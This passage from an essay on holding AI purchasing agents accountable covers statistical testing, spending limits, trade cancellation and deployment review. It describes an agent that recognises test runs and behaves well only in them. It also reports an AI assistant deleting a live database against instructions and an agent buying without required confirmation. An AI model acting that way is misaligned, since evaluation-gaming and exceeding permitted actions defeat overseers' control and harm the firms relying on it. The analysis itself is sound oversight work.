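Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in accountability themselves. An agent would decide which information to keep in case another agent later demanded an account, answer questions about its actions, and accept a remedy. The morning after the valve purchase, the purchasing agent could ask why the bill was so high, learn that the price had been per box, and request that future quotes state the unit, which might settle the dispute before lawyers got involved.

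This is a research agenda, and nobody has deployed such agents on an open marketplace. Evidence on models' written reasoning is also a reason for caution, because a fluent account may not describe what produced the decision. The approach looks most useful where the other agent can check the answer, for example by comparing a unit with the product sheet.

### 300 runs without a bad purchase

Suppose the vendor runs 300 independent negotiations in a simulated marketplace and the agent makes no bad purchases. If the true rate of bad purchases is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. An agent with a rate of 1% or more would therefore make at least one bad purchase in over 95% of such 300-negotiation tests, so the vendor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

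For other numbers of runs, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies only when no run fails. One bad purchase in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

A 1% limit still allows up to about 100 bad purchases a year at a firm that negotiates 10,000 times a year. Testing alone also cannot establish very low error rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error.

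The runs must also be independent. If the agent is deterministic, replaying one negotiation 300 times gives no more information than replaying it once. If the vendor wrote ten scripts and ran each thirty times, we learn a good deal about how the agent handles those scripts but little about how it behaves in the marketplace.

If the vendor reran the disputed night 300 times and got €12 every time, it might argue in court that the agent was sound, but the reruns would not prove this. The firm picked this night out of thousands because it went wrong, and an error that occurs once in a thousand runs will be absent from 300 reruns about three times in four. The reruns might also have left out the product sheet.

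Even a well-designed test goes out of date when the other agents change. Suppose the agent misreads half of all per-box quotes, and in March only one quote in 500 is per box. The rate of bad purchases is then 0.1%, and the agent has about a 74% chance of completing 300 test runs without one. By June, suppliers have noticed the weakness and quote per box in one negotiation out of five. The rate is now 10%, although nobody has changed the agent.

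The result is equally misleading if the agent recognises tests. An agent might detect 99% of test runs and behave perfectly in them, but fail 10% of the time when it detects no test. Its failure rate in testing is 0.1%, so it too passes 300 runs about 74% of the time. In real use it detects no test, so it fails 10% of the time. The rule of three is correct in both cases, but its bound applies only under the test conditions. AISI faced this problem when it could not tell whether newer models behaved better or had recognised its scenarios.

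Using recordings of real negotiations in a test makes it harder for the agent to recognise that it is being tested, and checking a random sample of actual purchases every week would reveal a change in the suppliers' behaviour. The weekly check, however, finds failures only after they have harmed the firm.

### Limits on what an agent may do

A firm can enforce a spending limit without understanding the model. If separate software rejects any valve order above €15 per unit, or any order after the day's total reaches €30,000, the firm knows the most it can lose in a day. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes such fixed rules, with an audit trail from which a reviewer can reproduce each decision to allow or block an action. The reason for blocking the order is also clear, because its price of €120 per unit was above the €15 limit.

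The limit has to be enforced outside the model. Telling a model not to overspend makes overspending less likely, but only a control that the model cannot bypass makes it impossible. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the required confirmation from its user.

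Badly chosen limits, such as a cap on each order with no daily cap, could let an agent place ten permitted orders in a row. Tight limits also block good purchases. When valves are scarce and a production line is about to stop, €18 may be a good price, but at two in the morning there may be nobody to approve it. A spending cap doesn't restrain an agent that does harm without spending anything, as Mythos 5 did.

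The AI Agent Index found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of its 30 agents. Four browser agents asked for approval before high-risk steps such as payments, while others gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun. The Index relied on public documents, so it may have missed some controls.

A limit could also help in a contract dispute if the other side can see it. Suppose the purchasing agent's credential stated that it could pay at most €15 per valve. A supplier whose agent accepted €120 would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

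### Cancelling a trade without explaining it

Stock exchanges have long cancelled some trades because the price was absurd. Within hours of the flash crash of 2010, long before anyone had explained it, US exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the worst of the fall. Traders complained that the exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold afterwards, so the exchanges adopted rules that set the thresholds in advance.

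A fixed threshold for cancelling trades is predictable but leaves many mistakes uncorrected. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares in about 150 companies by mistake. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of them, where prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight lost more than $440 million.

The valve marketplace's terms could let either side cancel an order within twelve hours if the price was more than three times the recent median. The €120 order would qualify, and nobody would have to investigate a model or anyone's state of mind. The drawback is that sellers could not safely ship the order or spend the money until the twelve hours had passed.

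Such a rule requires a trustworthy reference price, which a custom-made part doesn't have. And if the sellers' agents have all drifted towards a monopoly price, as in Lee's experiments, the median price rises too, so overpriced sales look normal.

### Reviewing the decision to deploy

Reviewers who cannot explain what an agent did can still question the people who deployed it. They can ask what the firm had tested, which failures it knew about, what limits it set and who was on call. Those people can testify, and they usually left e-mails and test reports from when they decided to deploy the agent.

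In the valve case, the firm knew that about one in a thousand negotiations ended in a bad purchase. If each bad purchase costs an extra €216,000, the expected loss is €216 per negotiation. A price cap that cost €2,000 to install would have paid for itself after ten negotiations. A court could therefore find the firm careless with its own money without knowing how the model misread the quote, and that finding would weaken the firm's claim against the vendor.

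The AI Act partly takes this approach. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. This allegation also concerns decisions made before any single output, and no court has ruled on it.

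Reviewers also have to decide whose decision to examine. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, with liability moving from user to developer as the user loses control. It draws on British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The comparison is weaker for a business that chooses how much freedom to give its agent. If the pump firm switched off the approval step to save time, it should not be able to shift liability to the vendor on the grounds that the agent was then highly autonomous.

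Reviewing a system's deployment can be far more efficient than reviewing each of its results. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used averaged income data to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The method was simple and predictable but unlawful. A Royal Commission examined how officials came to adopt it, which revealed more than a separate inquiry into each debt could have.

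But a reasonable decision to deploy can still produce a wrong result for one person. The authority that rejected the small trader's bid may have tested its software thoroughly and found that it errs in only one case in a hundred, but the trader's bid may be one of those cases. The trader needs an official with the power to reread the bid and reach a different decision, and a review of the testing cannot replace that.
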